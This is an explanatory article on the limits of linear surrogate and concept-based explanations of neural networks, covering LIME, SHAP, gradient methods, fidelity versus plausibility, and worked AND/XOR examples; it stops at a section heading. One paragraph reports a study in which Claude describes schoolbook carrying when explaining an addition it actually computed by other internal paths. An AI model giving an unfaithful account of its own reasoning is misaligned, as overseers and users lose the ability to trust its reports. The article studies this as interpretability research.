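# Linear approximations of neural network decisions and the limits of human concepts as explanations

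## What a linear explanation and a concept explanation claim

A neural network is a mathematical function that a training procedure has fitted to examples. Networks classify photographs, score loan applications and produce chatbot text. Engineers choose the training procedure but do not write the rules it produces, so a finished network comes with no explanation for its answers. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation.

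A complete explanation of a neural network would be the network itself, which may contain billions of numbers, so any explanation a person can read has to simplify. One common simplification replaces the network with a weighted sum, in which each word counts a certain amount for or against the answer. Another describes the network's workings in words people already use, such as "striped" or "past tense". Many methods do both. Either simplification can be wrong when the other is sound, and it is rarely clear from a failed explanation which one caused the problem.

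### Layers, activations and non-linearity

A network takes in a list of numbers, called the input variables, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph or the columns in a table of loan applicants. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which turns the list it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. Each entry in an activation is the output of one unit, or neuron. A list of 500 numbers is also a point in a space of 500 dimensions, so researchers talk about activation space and directions in it.

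The computation inside a layer is mostly multiplication and addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formula for a standard block of the transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the incoming activation, the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. The only other operation is σ, a fixed non-linear function that acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, σ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Without σ, a stack of such blocks could do nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

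With σ in place, even a single unit can do things that no weighted sum does. It can have a threshold: max(0, x − 1) stays at zero until x passes 1. It can saturate. Let x₁ and x₂ be two symptoms, each either absent (0) or present (1). The rule 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) gives 1 as soon as either symptom is present, and the other one then adds nothing. And it can contain an interaction, a case in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. The rule max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 only when both symptoms are present, so x₁ matters if x₂ is there and is irrelevant if it isn't. (The saturating rule is an interaction too, for the same reason.)

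No weighted sum reproduces the "both symptoms" rule. If a + bx₁ + cx₂ did, then a = 0, because the output is 0 when both symptoms are absent. The output is also 0 when only one symptom is present, so b = 0 and c = 0. But then the sum would be 0 when both are present, and it should be 1. The closest weighted sum, in squared error with all four cases counted equally, is −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is off by ¼ in every case.

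### Why people find weighted sums readable

A linear model is a weighted sum of variables plus a constant: y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes the usual interpretation, in which the sign of a weight gives the direction of a variable's influence and its size gives the strength. Linear models are appealing because a weight means the same thing whatever values the other variables take, so a reader can interpret the weights one at a time. Some non-linear models share this advantage. Generalised additive models replace each term kx with a curve f(x), and a reader can still plot and inspect each curve separately. Interactions between variables, rather than non-linearity itself, prevent a reader from interpreting the variables one at a time.

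*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how much a readable model helps people. The 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two variables or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box, but everyone was shown the same predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. In most of the experiments, people who saw weights were also worse at catching the model's large mistakes on odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This gap essentially disappeared when a note flagged the odd apartments, which suggests information overload. In a later analysis of the first two experiments,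 participants who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including those who saw no weights.

Linear models can be easier to interpret, but only under limited conditions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that they are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, because nobody can work through a sum with very many variables, and the individual terms mean nothing to a reader when the variables are heavily engineered. Correlated variables also make the weights hard to interpret. If floor area and number of rooms rise and fall together, weight can move from one to the other with hardly any change in the predictions, so the size of either weight tells a reader little.

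### A weighted sum of symptoms, and a zebra's stripes

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the standard everyday example of a linear explanation. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The weights come from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original on altered versions of this patient's record, so producing the list doesn't require looking inside the original model. The altered records, and how much each one counts, form the neighbourhood of the explanation. According to the explanation, within this neighbourhood a headache adds about the same amount to the flu score whatever the other symptoms are.

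A concept explanation claims something different, such as that the network labelled the picture "zebra" because of the stripes. The inputs are pixels, so no input variable stands for stripes. The claim is that something inside the network corresponds to "striped" and that the zebra score depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to test such claims. The user supplies pictures of striped things, and the method measures how sensitive the zebra score is to whatever those pictures have in common inside the network.

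Both kinds of explanation took their present shape within about two years. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced local surrogates in 2016 with LIME. In 2017, *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, matched the units of image networks to a fixed vocabulary of visual concepts, each an English word. Kim and colleagues' concept directions, which researchers usually date to the paper's publication in 2018, let users supply their own concepts.

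### Concepts and features

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise, such as "striped". A feature is a property that the network itself represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Many papers instead use "feature" to mean an input variable, and Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information as a concept, even if people can't name it. The narrower definitions are worth keeping because wider ones make it hard to ask how far concepts and features overlap.

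Human concepts and the features a classifier uses can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose, so the human concept of pose was not one of its features.

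Some features also match no human concept. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) showed that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the right label very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. The paper attributes adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a network err, to these patterns.

A near match between a unit in a network and a human concept may be more misleading than no match. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language network whose value tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that the familiar name does harm because it hides systematic differences between what the unit responds to and what people mean by sentiment. The paper's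 evidence for this particular unit is thin (it says the unit is "probably" unlike human sentiment), but the warning is fair, because a unit can correlate well with a human label without the label defining what the unit responds to.

A fixed vocabulary adds its own blind spot. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit matching a perfectly understandable concept will score badly if that concept is missing from their list. In the other direction, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit at all, and that even a match leaves open whether the network relies on the unit for that concept. (A concept that matches no single unit may still be a feature spread over many of them, so the low figure doesn't settle much by itself.)

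### Two assumptions, and how each fails alone

A linear explanation assumes that the network is close to linear where the explanation applies, which for LIME is near the input in question. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a version of this as the linearity assumption, under which some parts of the input matter more than others and their contributions are independent of each other. They take care not to endorse it. A concept explanation assumes that the list of concepts contains what the network uses.

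In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described two ways their own method, LIME, can fail. The terms of the explanation can be unsuitable. LIME explains a model's decision about an image by which patches are present or absent, so it can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia is in every patch. The linear form can also be unsuitable. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it, whatever terms the sum uses.

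A network might refuse a loan only when the applicant has both high debt and irregular income. Any loan officer would list both concepts, so no concept is missing from the explanation. But a linear explanation would still be wrong because, as with the "both symptoms" rule, every weighted sum of the two concepts misstates how they combine.

The wolf classifier has the opposite problem. It was a logistic regression on activations from an existing image network, so its score, a weighted sum that a fixed curve converts into a probability, is linear in those activations. But an explanation based on ears, muzzle, fur and posture would include nothing the classifier used. The missing concept can be an ordinary one. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that the most important concept for a widely used image network's "basketball" label was the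 players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 showed a jersey. A person choosing which concepts to test could easily have left jerseys out.

Whether a rule counts as linear depends on the list of terms. If the loan officer has a third term, "high debt together with irregular income", the refusal rule becomes a weighted sum with a single weight. Adding terms can always make an interaction linear in this way, but the list grows longer and its entries become harder to recognise. So it only makes sense to say that an explanation has the wrong form once the list is fixed, and comparing explanations that use different lists requires some care.

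### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does over a stated set of inputs, and plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

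An explanation can easily look plausible without reflecting what the network does. A saliency map colours each pixel of a picture by its supposed importance to the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. Maps of the plain gradient (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) did change. Maps from a popular method, Guided Backpropagation, did not, even when nothing the network had learned was left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Such a map can still convince a person because it shows the outline of the object in the picture, such as a bird.

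Kim and colleagues measured how badly saliency maps can mislead people. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, checked whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption, and asked 50 people to work out the answer from saliency maps. People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

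An explanation can also be faithful to the model without being plausible, and this can be more useful than an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Snow is a silly reason to call an animal a wolf, but "It is a wolf because of the snow" accurately describes how the wolf classifier decides. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted that classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

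Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation behind a model's outputs. An explanation can match the outputs without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from a study of the company's own model, Claude. To add 36 and 59, Claude runs two paths in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method predicts Claude's correct sums perfectly, but it is a false description of the steps Claude took. Output tests alone would never have revealed this, and researchers have no agreed test for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem.

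Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Finding a counterexample is not much help either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, an explanation is an approximation that loses information by definition, so it will always fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and which regions of the input. The "both symptoms" rule shows how much the region matters. Among patients who already have the second symptom, the output equals x₁, and a linear explanation is exact. Over all four combinations of symptoms, the best linear explanation is off by a quarter on each one.

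## How a linear explanation is fitted and where it stops matching the network

A weighted sum fits the "both symptoms" rule better in some neighbourhoods than in others. Any method that explains a network with a weighted sum requires choosing a neighbourhood, and methods often give different explanations because they use different neighbourhoods.

### LIME in four steps

LIME is the most popular local surrogate. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, run it on a photograph that an image network, Inception v3, labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. It works as follows:

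1. **Describe the input in readable terms.** A standard algorithm cuts the photograph into 11 patches. LIME then represents the photograph as a list of eleven 1s, one for each visible patch.
2. **Alter the input and query the network.** LIME draws random lists of 1s and 0s and turns each one back into a picture, painting every patch marked 0 in that patch's average colour. It runs the network on each picture and records the probability of "Eskimo dog".
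3. **Weight by closeness.** Pictures with more of the original showing count for more. With the distance measure Sokol and Flach use and LIME's default width, a picture with one hidden patch gets a weight of 0.98, one with six hidden patches gets 0.43 and one with ten gets 0.02.
4. **Fit a weighted sum.** LIME looks for the weighted sum g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where z runs over the altered pictures, π(z) is the closeness weight and f(z) is the network's probability. A penalty keeps the weights few or small.

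The two largest weights in the dog explanation are 0.41 and 0.33, on adjacent patches. According to the explanation, showing the second patch adds about 33 percentage points to the probability of "Eskimo dog", whatever else is visible. But when Sokol and Flach hid everything except the patch with the largest weight, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, and showing the second patch raised this only to 81%. The second patch adds little because the first is nearly enough on its own, and no choice of weights can express this saturating interaction.

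The colour used to paint over a patch also affects the explanation. A network needs a value for every pixel, so a patch can't simply be deleted. When Sokol and Flach used black instead of average colours on the same network, the top patch alone gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 9% rather than 77%, and the two patches swapped places in the explanation. They also point out that a patch of snow painted in its average colour still looks like snow, so LIME with average colours can hardly test whether snow matters.

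### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Several methods that look nothing like LIME also amount to fitting a weighted sum. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove this for eight popular methods, LIME included. Each one returns the solution to the same problem:

g* = arg min (g ∈ G) E (ξ ∼ Z) [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here f is the network, x₀ is the input to explain, and ξ is a random alteration of x₀ drawn from a distribution Z, which defines the neighbourhood. G is the set of models simple enough to serve as explanations, which for all eight methods means weighted sums. The loss ℓ measures how far apart the network and the weighted sum are on an altered input, and E averages the loss over the alterations. The explanation g* is the weighted sum closest to the network on average over the neighbourhood. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the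 loss.

A linear explanation can be fitted with either of two losses. Squared error, which LIME uses, compares the outputs of the weighted sum and the network, while gradient matching compares their gradients. The network's gradient at an input lists how fast the output rises as each variable rises with the others held fixed. A weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere, and that gradient is its list of weights. The weights with the smallest total squared difference from the network's gradients over the neighbourhood are the average of those gradients, so gradient matching gives the network's average gradient as the explanation.

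Four of the methods follow from this. The plain gradient is the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Integrated gradients scales the whole input down towards a baseline of zero, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the input. The multiplication comes from the chain rule, because this method scales the input rather than adding to it. Gradient × input does the same but scales the input down only infinitesimally.

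The other four methods use squared error. C-LIME adds random noise, as SmoothGrad does, and gives the same answer on average. Occlusion switches off one variable at a time, usually by setting it to zero, and records how far the output drops. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch off random sets of variables, but KernelSHAP uses closeness weights that make its answer equal to the Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Computing Shapley values directly means adding the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output from each variable.

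KernelSHAP's weight for an altered input that keeps k of M variables is proportional to (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of M. The denominator is zero when k is 0 or M, so the weight there is infinite. This forces the weighted sum to match the network exactly at the original input and at the input with every variable switched off. The other inputs get more weight when they keep nearly all or nearly none of the variables than when they keep about half.

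The eight methods don't all use the same units. For the model 3x at x = 2, the plain gradient is 3, while occlusion gives 6, the weight multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues checked this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 variables. SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input recovered the weights times the inputs. Both answers are faithful, but a reader who doesn't notice the different units will wrongly conclude that the methods disagree.

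Some popular methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, are not fits of this kind. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed. Han and colleagues exclude the method because its output is largely independent of the model it is supposed to explain.

### AND and XOR by hand

Two very small networks show how much the eight methods can differ. Each takes two variables, a and b, which are 1 when something is present and 0 when it is absent, though the networks also accept values in between.

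The AND network is max(0, 2a + 2b − 3). It gives 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, like the "both symptoms" rule. At (1, 1), the methods give these weights:

- **Gradient.** The sum inside the brackets is 1, so close to (1, 1) the network equals 2a + 2b − 3, and the gradient is (2, 2).
- **Occlusion.** Switching off either variable takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a weight of 1.
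- **Shapley values.** Whichever variable arrives first adds 0, and the one that arrives second adds 1. Averaged over both orders, each gets ½.
- **Integrated gradients.** On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum inside the brackets is 4t − 3 at the point (t, t). It is positive only for the last quarter of the line. The gradient is (2, 2) there and zero before, so the average is (½, ½).
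- **LIME.** If LIME uses ordinary straight-line distance, its closeness weights have the same effect as keeping each variable independently with some probability p. The best weight for a is then the average effect of switching a on. That effect is 1 when b is present and 0 otherwise, so the weight is p. It is ½ if all four corners count equally and approaches 1 as the neighbourhood narrows.

So the same variable, in the same network and at the same input, gets a weight of 2, 1 or ½, depending on the neighbourhood and loss chosen. Each weight comes from the weighted sum that fits best for that choice.

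R², a common measure of fit, is the fraction of variance explained: R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)², where f̄ is the network's average output. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a fit worse than that scores below 0. With all four corners counted equally, the best weighted sum for the AND network is the same as for the "both symptoms" rule. It is off by ¼ at each corner, so the squared errors add up to ¼. The network's outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their squared distances from the average of ¼ add up to ¾. R² is therefore 1 − ⅓, or ⅔.

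The network max(0, a + b − 1) has the same four corner values as the previous network. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP use only these corners, where each input is either on or off, so they explain the two networks identically even though the networks behave differently between the corners. The gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1) for this network and (2, 2) for the previous one.

The XOR network is max(0, a + b) − 2max(0, a + b − 1). It gives 1 when exactly one variable is present, and 0 otherwise. Switching a on raises the output by 1 if b is absent and lowers it by 1 if b is present. These effects cancel over the four corners, so the best weighted sum is the constant ½, with a weight of zero on both variables. It is off by ½ at every corner, and its R² is 0. These weights would suggest that neither variable matters, although together they determine the output completely. The gradient at (1, 1),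 however, is (−1, −1), which exactly describes how the output responds to small changes in a and b.

The table gives the weight each method assigns to a, which by symmetry is also the weight of b. Where noise is added, its standard deviation is 0.5.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | AND at (1, 1) | XOR at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Added noise, shrinking to nothing | Gradient matching | 2 | −1 |
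| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Gradient matching | 1.52 | −0.85 |
| C-LIME | Added noise | Squared error | 1.52 | −0.85 |
| Gradient × input | Scaling by a factor close to 1 | Gradient matching | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | ½ | 0 |
| Occlusion | One variable off at a time | Squared error | 1 | −1 |
| KernelSHAP | Any variables off, Shapley weights | Squared error | ½ | 0 |
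| LIME | Any variables off, closer inputs count more | Squared error | ½ to 1 | 0 to −1 |

Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood improves its score on both networks. If each variable stays on with probability 0.9, R² rises from 0.67 to 0.95 for AND and from 0 to 0.78 for XOR. The scores rise even though the interaction is still in the network, because the corner where both variables are off now makes up only 1% of the neighbourhood, and a weighted sum of two variables can always fit the other three corners exactly.

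Han and colleagues found a similar dependence in a trained network with three hidden layers. They altered the variables that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. When they set those variables to zero, the methods that switch variables off or scale the input did best. When they added a little noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. This agrees with their theorem that no explanation simpler than the network can be faithful over every neighbourhood.

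### Exactly linear, but only in small regions

The gradient of the XOR network is exact near (1, 1) because the network is linear there. Any network whose only non-linearity is max(0, ·) is also piecewise linear. Each unit is either on and passes on its weighted sum unchanged, or off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network therefore computes a single weighted sum. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, and inside that region the gradient and a constant describe the network completely.

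The AND network has two regions. Its output is 0 where 2a + 2b is below 3, and 2a + 2b − 3 elsewhere. The XOR network also has two regions within the unit square. Its output is a + b up to the line a + b = 1, and 2 − a − b beyond it.

The number of regions grows quickly with the size of the network. With two variables and a single layer of 100 units, each unit switches along a straight line, and 100 lines can cut the plane into as many as 5,051 regions. Every further layer can cut each of these again. If σ is a smooth curve instead of max(0, ·), the network has no exactly linear regions, but it is still almost linear over short distances. A classifier's final step, which turns scores into probabilities, also bends the output, so within a region only the scores are exactly linear.

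Readers usually ask about changes large enough to leave the region, such as whether the network would still have refused the loan without the irregular income, or still have recognised the dog with its face hidden. In the AND network, lowering a from 1 reduces the output at a rate of 2 until a reaches ½, where the unit switches off and the output stays at 0. Extending the gradient all the way to a = 0 would give an output of −1 instead of the true value of 0.

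A weighted sum fitted across many regions has a single slope, which has to approximate the slopes of all of them. The approximation is good when those slopes are similar, but in the XOR network they are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the fitted slope is zero. The mathematics doesn't determine which case is typical of trained networks, so researchers have had to measure it.

### When the neighbourhood shrinks

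Narrowing the neighbourhood can leave LIME with no fit at all, although it should improve the fit if networks are nearly linear at close range. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a wine classifier (a random forest, not a network) using neighbourhoods of several widths. At a width of 0.1, every weight in the explanation was zero.

This happens because LIME draws its altered inputs without regard to the width and applies the closeness weights afterwards. When the width is small, nearly all the weight lands on the explained input, and the best fit to a single point is a constant. S-LIME, which Gaudel and colleagues propose, draws altered inputs at the chosen distance from the start. For images, it fades patches slightly instead of hiding them. As the width approaches zero, the linear model's weights approach the network's gradient. S-LIME can't explain text classifiers,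 because it needs features that can take values between present and absent.

S-LIME fitted much better than LIME in most of the tests. For ResNet, a deep network, R² rose from 0.10 to 0.73 on one set of time series and from 0.44 to 0.87 on another. For AlexNet on small colour photographs, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. VGG16 showed no gain on handwritten digits (0.57 with LIME and 0.56 with S-LIME). For a logistic regression on criminal-justice records, R² rose from 0.42 to 1.00. Logistic regression is a weighted sum followed by a fixed curve, so a linear explanation has the right form for it at short range, and LIME's low score there came entirely from how it sampled.

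The gains for the deep networks are harder to interpret because Gaudel and colleagues scored each fit over its own neighbourhood and, for each method, chose the width with the highest average score. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so a high R² may only mean that S-LIME was fitted over a smaller neighbourhood. The best widths for three inputs to the same ResNet were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so no single default width can suit all three.

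### Deeper networks and surrogates that bend

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tested LIME on networks with four hidden layers, trained on eight tabular datasets. The R² of the weighted sums ranged from 0.24 on handwritten digits to 0.89 on the progression of diabetes. It was 0.30 on Californian house prices and 0.87 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural decision tree, which splits the data into cases like an ordinary decision tree but with gradual transitions, raised R² on the Californian prices from 0.30 to 0.96.

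Part of that gain comes from better sampling rather than from dropping the linear form. The same paper reports scores for GLIME, which still fits a weighted sum but samples closer to the explained input. GLIME scored 0.47 on the Californian prices, and the tree's extra flexibility probably explains most of the remaining improvement. GLIME did better than the tree on two of the eight tables, scoring 0.91 against 0.71 on the Ames prices and 0.83 against 0.79 on breast cancer. The weighted sums were also more repeatable. Over repeated runs on the digits, the average similarity between explanations was 0.98 for LIME and 0.82 for the tree.

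Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also trained networks of increasing depth and explained each one. As they added layers, the R² of the weighted sums fell more steeply than that of any other surrogate. With three or more hidden layers, it was often below 0.2 and sometimes close to zero. They conclude that linear models are "fundamentally incapable" of approximating the boundaries of deep networks. That goes too far, because weighted sums scored 0.87 and 0.89 on two tables for their own four-layer networks. Extra layers let a network bend more sharply, but the data and training determine whether it does.

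*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) separates the effect of sampling from the effect of the surrogate's form more cleanly. Its method, HF-LIME, fits a sum of hinges, functions such as max(0, x − t) that stay flat up to a threshold t and then rise in a straight line. A hinge has the same shape as a network's own thresholded unit. The fit can also multiply hinges together to express interactions. The paper compares HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits an ordinary weighted sum. The difference between LIME and LEMON is therefore due to sampling, and the difference between LEMON and HF-LIME is due to the surrogate's form.

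The tests covered five tabular datasets, three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths. Each fit was scored on 50,000 fresh altered inputs by root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the classifier's. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. For the neural networks alone, HF-LIME's error was only about 23% lower than LEMON's, because much of the benefit of hinges came from the random forests.

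The errors behind these averages vary widely. On diabetes data at the narrowest width, the errors for the network were 0.018 for LIME, 0.015 for LEMON and 0.001 for HF-LIME, so nearly all the gain came from allowing bends. On credit data at the widest, they were 0.876, 0.348 and 0.330, so better sampling removed most of LIME's error and bends removed almost none of the rest. Even the lowest of these three errors is too large for the explanation to be much use, so a surrogate with the right kind of non-linearity can still be far too simple for the neighbourhood it has to cover.

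### A good average with a bad fit at the input itself

R² and mean squared error are averages over a neighbourhood, and the input being explained may have very little effect on them. Burger measured how much this matters in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026). He trained a network with two hidden layers to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided. Around each point, he fitted a surrogate to 3,000 altered inputs and tested it on 4,500 others. The surrogates were logistic regressions, which pass a weighted sum through one fixed curve.

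The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point. The overall average mostly reflects inputs far from that point, because only 4.3% of the test inputs lay within 0.3 of it, while 78% lay more than 0.7 away, where the surrogate did best. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 19 percentage points on average.

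Burger also compared the surrogates with a constant guess. Their squared error was 74% lower than the constant's over the whole neighbourhood but only 26% lower close to the explained point. The size of this gap may differ in other settings, because he chose a hard case, with points right on the network's decision boundary and a neighbourhood that was wide compared with the crescents. But people are most likely to want explanations for points near a boundary.

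In a separate experiment on census records, with a random forest as the model, Burger tested how LIME's weights changed when the altered records were sampled differently. Shuffling every column independently changed the top variable in 20% of explanations, while the error on real records nearby rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Even a second draw from the same pool of records changed the top variable in 8% of cases. Quite different weights can therefore fit a model about equally well, so a fidelity score isn't enough to choose between them.

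One remedy is to require the weighted sum to exactly equal the network's output at the explained input. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) call this anchoring, and they tested it on neural networks for 16 tables of data, with ten inputs from each. All explanations could use at most five non-zero weights, and the networks' outputs lay between −1 and 1. LIME never matched the network's output at the explained input in the 160 cases. Its average error per table ranged from 0.03 on medical charges to 0.78 on Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the error was more than 1, which is large enough for the weighted sum to give the opposite classification from the network.

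On many of the tables, LIME had a slightly lower average error over the neighbourhood than the anchored fits, because they had to be right at one particular point and LIME did not. Koriche and colleagues therefore also measured what they call relevance error. Suppose a bank's network approves a loan and the explanation given is high income and low debt. The relevance error is roughly the share of other applicants with the same weighted total whom the network would turn down. LIME's relevance error was higher than that of the anchored fits on 15 of the 16 tables and equal on the other. On credit approvals, it was 4.3%, against 0.7% for the anchored fits.

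They also prove that the average error of an anchored explanation limits its relevance error. In their neighbourhoods, each variable keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), where a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood. All k variables in an explanation therefore keep their values with probability (1 + e^−σ)^−k. Inputs that keep them all have the same weighted total as the explained input, and with an anchored explanation that total equals the network's original output. Averaging non-negative errors over only some of the inputs can raise the average by at most a factor of one over the probability of those inputs. So the relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the average error. With five weights and σ = 1 this factor is 4.8, and the largest ratio of relevance error to average error they measured for an anchored explanation was 1.95. The proof doesn't cover LIME, whose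 ratio reached 5.2 on one table.

On the four tables used to test different numbers of altered inputs, LIME had a higher relevance error with 100,000 altered inputs than the anchored fits had with 100.

### Where weighted sums fit well

Weighted sums match the network well when it is nearly linear over the neighbourhood. One reason this can happen is that the neighbourhood is small. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, LEMON's weighted sums had an error of 0.007 for the wine network at the narrowest width, slightly better than the hinges at 0.008. At the widest, the weighted sums had an error of 0.34 for the same network.

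The other reason is that the network has learned a simple relationship. S-LIME reached an R² of 0.97 on a small network with one hidden layer trained on diabetes data, almost as high as on a logistic regression trained on the same data. It reached 0.79 on a similar network trained on the criminal-justice records. Larger networks can also learn simple relationships, as the four-layer networks for diabetes progression and Ames house prices show.

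In the experiments by Koriche and colleagues, the weighted sums were much closer to networks that predict quantities than to networks that sort inputs into classes. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible error, their average errors were between 0.001 and 0.024 for quantities and between 0.10 and 0.23 for classes. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because the classifiers output only −1 or 1, and a straight line fits a step badly even when the rule behind it is simple.

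A low squared error can also mean that the output hardly varies, in which case a constant would fit just as well. On the medical charges table, a constant fit worse. Five weights reproduced the network, which has three hidden layers, with an error of 0.001, while a competing method that collapsed to a constant had an error of 0.013.

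## What a local linear explanation allows a reader to conclude

A weighted sum can match a model exactly on every input in its neighbourhood and still mislead a reader about other inputs. Suppose a model outputs sin(πx) and the input to explain is x = 1, where the output is 0. Occlusion sets x to 0, which leaves the output at 0, so x gets a weight of zero and the weighted sum fits both points exactly. But halving x would raise the output to 1, its maximum. Han and colleagues give a similar example with sine functions.

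People usually read an explanation to learn how the network would treat other inputs. A radiologist, for example, may want to know if the network would give the same diagnosis without the watermark on the X-ray. A fidelity score covers only the neighbourhood where the explanation was tested, so it can't by itself justify conclusions about inputs outside that neighbourhood. Several theorems give conditions under which the rest of the explanation can't justify them either.

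### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that an explanation which fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other, unless the network is as simple as the explanation. They start by defining a distance between the network f and the class G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min (g ∈ G) max (x) ℓ(f, g, x)

The distance d is the smallest value that any simple model g achieves for its largest error ℓ over all inputs x. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits near an input, its largest error is at least d in another neighbourhood of that input.

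In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight line from the explained input to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's largest error anywhere, which is at least d.

For the AND network, max(0, 2a + 2b − 3), every weighted sum is off by at least ⅜ somewhere in the unit square. The gradient at (1, 1) gives the weighted sum 2a + 2b − 3, which is exact near (1, 1) but off by 3 at (0, 0).

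If the network is itself a weighted sum, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't specify where the bad neighbourhood is. It might consist of inputs that never occur, such as applicants with impossible incomes, so the error would do no harm. No explanation is best for every purpose, but that is no reason to distrust one inside its own neighbourhood.

### Scores that have to add up

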